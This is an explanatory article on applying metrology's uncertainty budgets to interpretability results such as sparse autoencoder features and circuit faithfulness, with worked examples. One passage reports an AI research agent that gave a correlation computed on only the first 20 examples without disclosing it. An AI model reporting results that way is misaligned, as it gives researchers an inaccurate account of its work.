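# Uncertainty budgets for interpretability results

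## What do feature and circuit studies report, and why do the results need error bars?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers record the numbers the network computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers represent and how they produce the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field as a possible way to predict and control AI systems, since tests of behaviour alone can miss a good deal. Two kinds of result recur in work on language models: features, which are claims about what a model represents, and circuits, which are claims about which of its parts carry out a task.

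Features and circuits both come from a measuring procedure with settings, random choices and a limited sample of text. In metrology, the science of measurement, a laboratory states an uncertainty with each result and supports it with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every known source of doubt, its size, and how the sizes combine. Interpretability researchers don't customarily do this. To see what such a budget would involve, it helps to know how they obtain features and circuits, and which steps could have turned out differently.

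### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in the field usually use for tests, each list has 768 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore suppose that a model stores concepts as directions in the 768-dimensional space, with more of these directions than dimensions and only a few in use at any moment.

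A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find those directions. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$, rewrites it as a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of length $m$ that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Written out entry by entry, the encoder and the decoder in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are

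$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

The SAE learns the vectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offsets $a_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The function $\sigma$ is one such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each decoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a direction in the model's activation space, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. A feature is one entry $i$ of this dictionary, consisting of the direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the inputs on which $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero.

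The researcher chooses the width $m$, often as a multiple of $n$, as in the early language-model work *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 16,384 entries for GPT-2, about 21 for every dimension of the activations. The researcher also chooses how to enforce sparsity. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$. Older designs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, while the newer "TopK" design keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Gerasimov's team keeps 64. Neither the error term nor the penalty measures what a feature means, so a feature gets a label such as "legal language" only when a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is active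 and writes one.

A random seed, a number that fixes the computer's pseudo-random draws, determines the initial weights for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed, keeping the model and data the same, and got different sets of features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also selects the text samples for training and evaluation, so changing it varies more than it does in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

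### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Each layer of a standard language model contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Researchers can draw the model as a graph with the heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into a later one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph, usually small, that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour.

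The most studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right continuation is "Mary". A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's, measures how strongly the model favors the right name. Over 100,000 prompts of this type, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this difference to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group, the "Name Mover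 Heads", copies the remaining name to the output.

Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing an internal activation with another value to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the same component's activation on a corrupted prompt such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", where no name is the correct answer. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar.

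Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. For the indirect object task it is a ratio of logit differences, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write as a percentage:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} \ \text{(circuit only)}}{\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} \ \text{(full model)}} \times 100.$$

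The 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 87%.

Even this simple quantity has more than one definition. Hanna and colleagues compute $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts. For indirect objects the two formulas nearly agree, because the corrupted prompt leaves John and Mary about equally likely, so $b'$ is close to zero. They differ more on a task such as subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt ("The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet") reverses the right answer. If $b'$ were exactly $-b$, a circuit with half the model's performance would score 50% by $m/b$ and 75% by Hanna and colleagues' formula.

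### How researchers find a circuit automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and several algorithms now do it. In outline they score every edge by how much ablating it changes the model's performance on a prompt, average each edge's score over a set of prompts, and keep the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this is an estimation problem of a familiar kind. The quantity of interest for an edge $e$ is its expected score $\mu_e$ over all the prompts that call for the behaviour. The researcher has only a finite sample of $N$ prompts $x_i$, each with a corrupted partner $x_{\text{corr},i}$, and uses the sample mean instead:

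$$\hat{S}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(e, x_i, x_{\text{corr},i}).$$

A selection rule then turns the list of means into a graph. Like any mean, each $\hat{S}(e)$ has sampling error. Selection can amplify the effect of that error because the rule keeps edges above a cut-off in full and drops those below it, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can change the graph.

Computing exact scores for GPT-2 small on a thousand prompts would require more than 32 million runs of the model, one for each edge on each prompt, so most researchers approximate the scores.

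Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned edge attribution patching (EAP) into a discovery algorithm in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the difference between the corrupted and clean activations by the gradient of the performance measure at the clean prompt. It scores all edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

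EAP can score an important edge near zero when the slope is flat at the clean prompt, even if moving all the way to the corrupted prompt would change the output considerably. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, fixes this by averaging the slope over several points (five in their experiments) on the straight line between the two inputs.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's approximate scores with exact ones on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found weak agreement ($R^2 = 0.27$). On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered the hand-found circuits better than a slower algorithm that uses exact ablations. They add that hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect, so matching them well is a noisy sign of success.

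### What an error bar could attach to

The outputs of all this work take different forms, and an uncertainty looks different for each.

Some results are plain numbers, such as a faithfulness of 87%, a reconstruction error, or a mean logit difference. These can carry a standard deviation or an interval, as in any other science, provided the reader is told what it refers to. According to the conference checklist printed in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), authors should state which source of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error of the mean. For example, if the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across 400 independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is only 0.1. The standard deviation describes how much the prompts differ, while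 the standard error describes how precisely the researcher knows their average.

Other outputs are sets, such as the edges of a circuit or the features in a dictionary. A set can't have a "plus or minus" range, but researchers can repeat the procedure and report how much the resulting sets overlap, or how often each member recurs. A faithfulness score can't replace these measurements, because different circuits can score about equally well. Wang and colleagues found this when they compared their main circuit with a smaller one that left out some of its heads. Their completeness tests, which knocked out further heads and checked whether the circuit and the model still behaved alike, revealed the smaller circuit's shortcomings more easily.

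The verbal label is the hardest output to put an error bar on. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine Spanish article could mean "the person is a doctor" or "the person is male". The model is biased under the first reading but not the second. More sentences like those in the training data would make the measurement of the neuron's behaviour more precise, but only a different kind of sentence, such as one about a male nurse, would help show which label is right.

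### How often uncertainty goes unreported

Most readers get a single value, graph or label. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit discovery results are "seldom reported with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses", and when they repeated the process, the circuits they found differed substantially from run to run. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which leaves room for cherry-picking.

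*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads interpretability research, reruns its code and works through a pass-or-fail checklist. The paper applies it to a small sample of 30 research outputs: ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate known results, ten projects in which an AI agent pursued open questions (such as how a model represents sarcasm), and ten code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. One checklist item requires key results to come with error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and with an explanation of what variability these capture. Projects failed this item more often than any other check on whether their evidence supported their conclusions. Overall, 80% failed it, made up of all twenty AI-made outputs and four of the ten human repositories.

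The 40% figure for human work is of most interest here, but it is very uncertain. Bai and colleagues chose the ten repositories, and even if they had been a random sample of published work, an exact 95% interval would run from about 12% to 74%. Only one human expert checked each of the 30 outputs, and the experts were members of the team. However, the agent and the experts agreed on most of the consistency items in at least nine cases out of ten, and it is easy to tell whether a write-up contains error bars. The 80% figure is better read as a sign that omitting error bars is common than as a rate for the field.

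An AI agent studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. When MechEvalAgent reran the analysis, it got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the rerun used the whole dataset. Reporting an interval around 0.66 would have required the agent to disclose the number of examples, and the interval might well have included 0.72.

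### Recurrence and survival

A reader wants to learn two things from an error bar. The first is whether the result would recur if somebody repeated the work with the same method, a new random seed and fresh prompts of the same kind. The second is whether it would hold under another reasonable method, with a different ablation, scoring algorithm or rule for choosing edges. Méloux and colleagues make the same distinction for circuits, calling the first variance and the second robustness.

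Answering the first question does not answer the second. A team could rerun one ablation procedure on a hundred fresh sets of prompts, get a faithfulness between 86% and 88% every time, and still not know what another procedure would have given. Procedures commonly differ between studies. When Miller and colleagues compared those of seven published studies, each differed from all the others in at least one respect.

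## How is an uncertainty budget built?

An uncertainty budget lists doubts about recurrence and doubts about survival in one table and expresses both as standard deviations. Many metrologists used to separate "random" errors, which show up as scatter between repetitions, from "systematic" errors, which come from the method and stay the same each time, and they disagreed about how to combine the two. Laboratories around the world now use the rules in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM).

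### Where the rules come from

Work on the GUM began in 1977, according to its core text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). That year the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked its bureau to find a common way of stating uncertainty. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted an agreed procedure, but they disagreed on which one. Experts from 11 national laboratories then met and wrote a short recommendation in 1980, which a group under the International Organization for Standardization expanded into a full guide, dated 1993. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), founded in 1997, now maintains the guide. Its 2008 edition is the 1995 printed text with minor corrections.

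JCGM has since added further parts, including one from 2020 on developing a measurement model, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reprints as *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020). In the newest introduction to the whole set, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), JCGM accepts that some measurements are essentially computational, so a faithfulness score doesn't fall outside the GUM just because it comes from software. The 2008 text is narrower and deals mainly with "a well-defined physical quantity", of which "well-defined" is the harder condition for interpretability to meet.

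### Defining the measurand

In the GUM, an uncertainty describes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", the quantity the measurement is meant to determine. The first step is to define the measurand precisely enough that it has a single value for the purpose at hand.

JCGM illustrates this with a steel bar about a metre long. Anyone who wants its length to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature and pressure, and perhaps how the bar is supported, because a metre of steel grows by roughly 12 micrometres for each degree of warming. These details don't matter to the nearest millimetre. If the definition omits a detail that does matter, several values fit it equally well, and measuring more carefully can't rule any of them out. Metrologists call the remaining doubt definitional uncertainty, and it belongs in the budget whenever it is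 large enough to affect the result.

"The faithfulness of this circuit" is an incomplete definition in the same sense. A complete one would name the model, the circuit, the kind of prompt, the ablation and which of the two faithfulness formulas is used. The spread between ablations can count as uncertainty or mean that researchers are measuring several different things, depending on what they want to claim.

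### Writing the measurement model

People usually work a measurand out from other quantities. The measurement model is the function that does this:

$$y = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N).$$

Here $y$ is the estimate of the measurand and $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the estimates of the inputs. For a faithfulness ratio, the inputs are the two mean logit differences, and $f$ divides one by the other. The function $f$ can also be an algorithm with no explicit formula, so the definition covers most interpretability pipelines, provided they output a number.

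The model has to include every quantity that contributes appreciably to the uncertainty, even one that leaves the estimate unchanged. A common way to include such a quantity is to add a correction whose best estimate is zero. In one of JCGM's examples, repeated voltmeter readings have a mean $\bar V$ of 0.928571 volts. According to the manufacturer's specification, the meter could be off by up to 15 microvolts in either direction. The model is therefore $V = \bar V + \Delta V$, with $\Delta V$ estimated as zero. The correction doesn't change the reported voltage, but it includes the meter's possible error in the calculation.

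JCGM also lists ten possible sources of uncertainty. They include an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured, samples that don't represent that quantity, approximations in the method, and variation between repetitions under apparently identical conditions. These sources overlap, so a team can count the same effect twice. For example, if a team draws new prompts and a new random seed for every run, the scatter between runs already includes the effect of the seed, and a separate line for seeds would count it again.

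### Sizing each input

Each input needs a standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation gets this from a statistical analysis of repeated observations. For $n$ independent observations $q_1, \dots, q_n$ with mean $\bar q$,

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(q_k-\bar q)^2, \qquad u(\bar q) = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the observations, and $u(\bar q)$ is the standard error of their mean.

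With few observations, $s$ is very uncertain. For normally distributed data, JCGM gives its relative uncertainty as 10% for 50 observations, 24% for ten, 36% for five and 52% for three. If a researcher trains an SAE with three different seeds and reports the standard deviation of some score, that standard deviation is therefore uncertain by about half its value.

Each observation must also come from repeating the whole procedure. If a laboratory measures a property of a material using only one specimen, $s$ leaves out the variation between specimens, however many readings it takes. Similarly, if a claim is about SAEs trained a certain way in general, scoring a single trained SAE on a thousand passages leaves out the variation between SAEs.

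A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier data, a specification, a published value or general knowledge. Most of the work is in converting that information into a standard deviation. If a certificate gives a 95% interval, for instance, one normally divides its half-width by 1.96. Sometimes all that anyone knows is that the value lies within a distance $a$ of the estimate, with no reason to prefer one part of that range to another. This is a rectangular distribution, and its standard deviation is

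$$u = \frac{a}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.58a.$$

For the voltmeter, $a$ is 15 microvolts and $u$ is 8.7 microvolts. If values near the middle of the range were more likely, a triangular distribution could be used instead, giving $u = a/\sqrt 6$, or about $0.41a$. The assumed shape therefore makes only a moderate difference, and choosing $a$ takes most of the judgement. When such a component is a large part of the total uncertainty, JCGM recommends collecting more data about it.

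### Type A and Type B do not mean random and systematic

"Type A" and "Type B" describe how somebody arrived at a number, while "random" and "systematic" describe how an effect behaves. Readers of the GUM often equate Type A with random and Type B with systematic, but JCGM states that the categories "are not substitutes for the words 'random' and 'systematic'". Either type of evaluation can apply to either kind of effect. For example, a team could estimate the correction for a constant bias by repeated comparison with a reference, which is Type A, or take the scatter between prompts from an earlier paper, which is Type B.

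One reason to classify the evaluation instead of the effect is that the same effect can be random or systematic depending on how people use the result. An SAE's seed is a source of random variation across many training runs. But if a group publishes one trained SAE and twenty other groups use it in their studies, the seed's effect becomes systematic, because all twenty studies share the quirks of that one seed and none of the groups can average them out by collecting more text.

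A well-founded Type B estimate may be more reliable than a Type A estimate from only three or five observations, because so few observations determine a standard deviation poorly.

### What to do about a known bias

JCGM's rule is to correct a result for any recognised systematic effect that is large enough to matter. The budget then contains the uncertainty of the correction, which may be much smaller than the original bias. For example, a voltmeter disturbs the circuit it measures, and the reading is noticeably wrong when the component under test has a high resistance. The person measuring can calculate the error from the impedances of the meter and the component and remove it. Those impedances are also measured, and their uncertainties carry over to the corrected voltage. Except in very special circumstances, JCGM advises against leaving the bias in and reporting a wider error bar instead.

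A short formula shows how a correction and ordinary scatter combine. Suppose every observation $q_k$ needs the same offset $\alpha$ and scale factor $\beta$, so that the corrected value is $\alpha + \beta q_k$. The mean of the corrected values, $z$, has the squared uncertainty

$$u^2(z) = u^2(\alpha) + \bar q^{\,2}u^2(\beta) + \beta^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. In an invented example, $\beta$ is exactly 1, the offset is uncertain by 0.05, and the scatter between prompts is 2. The uncertainty of the mean is then 0.11 with 400 prompts and 0.051 with 40,000, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 0.05.

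A budget can also include an offset of unknown size, if someone suspects it exists and can put limits on it. JCGM gives the example of a procedure that calculates an input from a power series whose higher-order terms are poorly known. These terms shift every result by the same unknown amount, so repeating the procedure doesn't reveal the shift. Edge attribution patching (EAP) has this problem because its gradient approximation keeps only the first-order term of such a series. A budget for an EAP score would need a line for this error, which researchers could estimate by running exact ablations on a sample of edges.

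The GUM justifies such a line by treating probability as a degree of belief and not only as a long-run frequency. An offset with one fixed value can then have a distribution, which describes what people know about the offset. Statisticians who accept only frequencies would object that a fixed value has no distribution. The budget excludes blunders, such as a bug in the analysis code, and effects that nobody suspects.

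### Combining the inputs

The result usually depends more strongly on some inputs than on others. The sensitivity coefficient $c_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$ is the change in $y$ per unit change in $x_i$. If $f$ is a program, one can raise and lower the input by its standard uncertainty, rerun the program each time and take half the difference between the outputs, which gives $c_i u(x_i)$ directly. The GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty then gives the combined standard uncertainty $u_c(y)$:

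$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2\,u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} c_i c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $r(x_i,x_j)$ is the correlation coefficient between two input estimates. If the inputs are independent, this coefficient is zero and only the first sum remains. The voltmeter's 12 microvolts of Type A uncertainty and 8.7 of Type B then combine to $\sqrt{12^2 + 8.7^2} \approx 15$ microvolts. Because the contributions are squared, small ones add little to the total, and one a fifth the size of the largest raises it by only 2%.

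The second sum is the covariance term, which can change the answer a lot, though people are often tempted to leave it out. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. An error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so their total resistance in series has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating them as independent gives 0.32 ohm. JCGM's 2023 introduction warns against omitting such dependencies without justification. A shared error accumulates in a sum, but much of it cancels in a difference or a ratio.

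### A worked example: the faithfulness ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A team tests a circuit for the indirect object task on 400 prompts. With the circuit alone, the mean logit difference $C$ is 3.0 and the standard deviation across prompts is 2.4, so $u(C) = 2.4/\sqrt{400} = 0.12$. For the full model, the mean $M$ is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.0, so $u(M) = 0.10$. The faithfulness $F = C/M$ is 0.857, or about 86%. The sensitivity coefficients are

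$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial C} = \frac{1}{M} = 0.286, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial M} = -\frac{C}{M^2} = -0.245.$$

The team ran the circuit and the full model on the same prompts, and a prompt that produces a large logit difference in one tends to produce a large one in the other. If $C_k$ and $M_k$ are the two values for prompt $k$, the covariance of the means is

$$u(C,M) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(C_k - C)(M_k - M).$$

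Dividing this by $u(C)\,u(M)$ gives the correlation coefficient, which is 0.8 in this example.

| Source | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Evaluation | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution to $u_c^2$ (× 10⁻⁴, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's mean logit difference, $C$ | 3.0 | 0.12 | Type A, 400 prompts | 0.286 | 11.76 |
| Full model's mean logit difference, $M$ | 3.5 | 0.10 | Type A, same 400 prompts | −0.245 | 6.00 |
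| Correlation between $C$ and $M$ | 0.8 | – | Type A, paired values | – | −13.43 |
| **Faithfulness, $F$** | **0.857** | **0.021** | | | **4.32** |

The combined standard uncertainty is about 0.02. If the team had ignored the correlation, it would have got 0.04. The result also depends on the strength of the correlation, falling from 0.028 at a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.016 at 0.9. Readers therefore can't work out the uncertainty of the ratio from a paper that prints separate error bars for the circuit and the full model but not the correlation.

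Further lines are easy to add. Suppose the team ran the model in low-precision arithmetic, which might shift the ratio by up to 0.01 either way. A rectangular distribution with those limits has a standard uncertainty of 0.006, which raises the total only from 0.021 to 0.022.

So far, the budget covers only the sampling of prompts. The 0.02 is how much the ratio would typically change if the team drew 400 new prompts of the same kind and kept everything else the same, so it is evidence about recurrence but not about survival. The uncertainty from the choice of ablation, prompt template or search settings would each need its own evidence, though a random-effects model can estimate several such sources from one experiment.

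### Expanding and reporting

For readers who want an interval, the GUM defines the expanded uncertainty

$$U = k\,u_c(y),$$

where the coverage factor $k$ is usually between 2 and 3. If the distribution is roughly normal and plenty of data stand behind $u_c$, then $k = 2$ gives an interval with a level of confidence of about 95% and $k = 3$ one of about 99%. The effective degrees of freedom express how much data there is. When they are few, $k$ has to be larger: a 95% interval needs 2.26 for a mean of ten observations and 2.78 for a mean of five.

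JCGM recommends defining the measurand in the report and saying what the number after the "±" sign stands for. In the example, the team would report a faithfulness of 0.857 ± 0.042, where 0.042 is an expanded uncertainty with $k = 2$ and $u_c = 0.021$, for a level of confidence of about 95%. Stating $k$ lets others recover $u_c$ for use in later calculations. The detailed report should also list every component and how the team evaluated it. JCGM considers a report complete if a later reader could update the result when new information arrives.

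Researchers can also check a budget by repeating the measurement many times. The results should scatter about as much as the budget predicts from the effects that vary between repetitions. This comparison excludes constant offsets because they add nothing to the scatter. Much more scatter than predicted is a sign that the model has left something out.

### When the denominator is small

The law of propagation replaces $f$ with a straight line near the estimates. This works well if $f$ is nearly straight over the range of the uncertainties, but a ratio isn't nearly straight when its denominator could be close to zero.

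Suppose the model in the example can barely do the task, so that both logit differences are ten times smaller, 0.30 and 0.35, while their uncertainties and correlation stay the same. The ratio is still 0.857. The law of propagation, which uses a straight-line approximation, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.21 and, with $k = 2$, an interval from 0.44 to 1.27. If the inputs are normally distributed, the central 95% of the ratio's actual distribution runs from 0.32 to 1.30. Without the correlation, the two intervals differ more, with 0.01 to 1.70 from the approximation and 0.18 to 2.32 from the actual distribution. For the original numbers, they agree to within about 0.001.

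A part of the GUM published in 2008 describes a more general method, Monte Carlo propagation. A computer repeatedly draws a set of input values from their joint distribution, which includes their correlations, and calculates the output for each set. The outputs approximate the full distribution of the measurand, and their percentiles give an interval. JCGM treats Monte Carlo results as the benchmark for checking the straight-line method. For a ratio with a small denominator, percentiles are safer than a standard deviation, because a few draws with a denominator close to zero can produce enormous ratios, and the standard deviation of the simulated values does not converge.

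The definition of the measurand also has to specify the order of averaging, because different orders can give different answers. A team can divide the mean logit differences, as Wang and colleagues did, or calculate a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. In the second case, a few prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average.

### Classes and labels

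So far the result has always been a number. A feature's label, such as "legal language", has no magnitude, so metrologists call it a nominal property. The official vocabulary of metrology restricts the word "measurement" to quantities and calls the equivalent process for nominal properties "examination". Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that the GUM has no general method for nominal properties. One part of the GUM covers measuring a quantity and checking whether it falls within fixed limits, but a trained classifier has additional uncertainty from its training.

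Bilson's team, based mainly at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, lists five sources of uncertainty for a classifier:

- errors in the training data,
- inputs that don't determine the class,
- the choice of model type,
- the fitted parameters,
- errors in the new data to be classified.

The translation model's neuron could mean either "doctor" or "male", since every training sentence fits both. This is a case where the inputs don't determine the class.

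In place of a standard deviation, Bilson and colleagues propose reporting a probability $p_k$ for each of the $K$ possible classes, with the probabilities adding up to 1. It is possible to compress these into a single number, but the available statistics behave differently. The most common is the entropy, which in its normalised form is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_K p_k.$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. The paper compares two predictions over six classes, both of which give the top class a probability of 0.5. The first gives each of the other five classes 0.1, while the second gives the runner-up 0.46 and the remaining four 0.01 each. The second has lower entropy (0.50 versus 0.84) because it puts 0.96 of the probability on two classes. Wilcox's variation ratio, which uses only the top probability, is 0.60 for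 both.

For further calculations, Bilson and colleagues recommend keeping all the probabilities, since nobody can normally recover them from a summary. Suppose a later quantity $z$ has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ if the true class is $k$. Its overall mean and variance are then

$$\bar\mu = \sum_{k} p_k\mu_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \sum_{k} p_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{k} p_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

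The first sum in the variance is the ordinary measurement uncertainty within each class, and the second comes from not knowing the class. As an invented example, suppose the translation neuron contributes 0.40 to gender bias if it means "doctor" and 0 if it means "male", with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 in either case. If the probabilities of the two meanings are 0.7 and 0.3, the mean contribution is 0.28 and its standard uncertainty is 0.19, nearly all of which comes from not knowing which meaning is correct. The mean is misleading because 0.28 is an unlikely value under either meaning. Reporting the two cases separately, with their probabilities, would be more informative.

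Bilson and colleagues tried their approach on satellite images of a 20-by-20-kilometre area in Scotland, sorting pixels into forest, cropland, grassland and settlements. They trained a classifier on a tenth of the 2020 pixels in their dataset and tested it on the other pixels, from both 2020 and 2021. It misclassified 1.2% of pixels in 2020 and 5.7% in 2021. The error in its probabilities grew by an even larger factor, from 0.08 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always quoting each class's overall frequency. The stated uncertainties therefore became much less trustworthy within a year, even though the area was the same and the pixels were easy to classify. The dataset included only pixels whose class had been stable for three years and which an earlier map had classified with over 95% probability. In a second study, a neural network used to detect an irregular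 heartbeat in signals from wearable devices was wrong 21% of the time. The method behind its probabilities covered uncertainty in the fitted parameters but not in the choice of network, which Bilson and colleagues describe as a usual omission in machine learning.

Both studies had a fixed list of classes and a set of labelled examples for checking the probabilities. Somebody who labels an SAE feature has neither, because the possible labels are open-ended phrases, several of which may fit the same passages, and there is no set of correct labels to check them against. A probability of 0.7 for "doctor" would therefore be a Type B judgement, with no obvious way to check whether labels given that probability are right 70% of the time.

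## How much do sparse autoencoder features depend on the random seed and training settings?

A label such as "legal language" describes one feature in one trained SAE. Retraining the SAE with a new seed may or may not produce a similar feature. Studies have found that anywhere from under 2% to over 90% of features recur. The range is this wide partly because training settings differ, and partly because studies use different rules for deciding when two features are the same.

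### Matching features between two runs

The entries of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them leaves the output unchanged, so entry 500 in one run has no special relation to entry 500 in another, and researchers have to pair features by similarity. They usually compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}'_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{w}'_j\|},$$

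which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The Hungarian algorithm pairs the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. Best-match assignment takes less computation. It matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if another feature already has that neighbour. The choice makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) of 0.978.

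Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Chance matches at this threshold are unlikely because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Among 16,384 random directions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this on real dictionaries by randomly rotating one of them before matching, and found no pairs that reached 0.7.

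Gerasimov's team took the threshold from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), where it had been chosen for another purpose. Leask's team added features one at a time from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 entries to one with 768. Features with no match above 0.7 in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction by supplying missing information, while those with a closer match tended to worsen it by duplicating what it already represented. For two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, the effect changed from improvement to harm at 0.4. A stability figure is therefore incomplete without its threshold, which is part of the definition of the quantity being measured.

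### Two runs with 30% in common

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors, and call a feature shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

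Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features seem to be meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature is active, but the feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. Someone who trains only one SAE will miss features like this without knowing it.

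The 30% figure for Llama comes from a single pair of training runs with different seeds, so we can't estimate from it how much the share varies from pair to pair. A standard error that treats each feature as an observation would be about 0.1 percentage points, but it would leave out the variation between training runs.

### Reappearance probability

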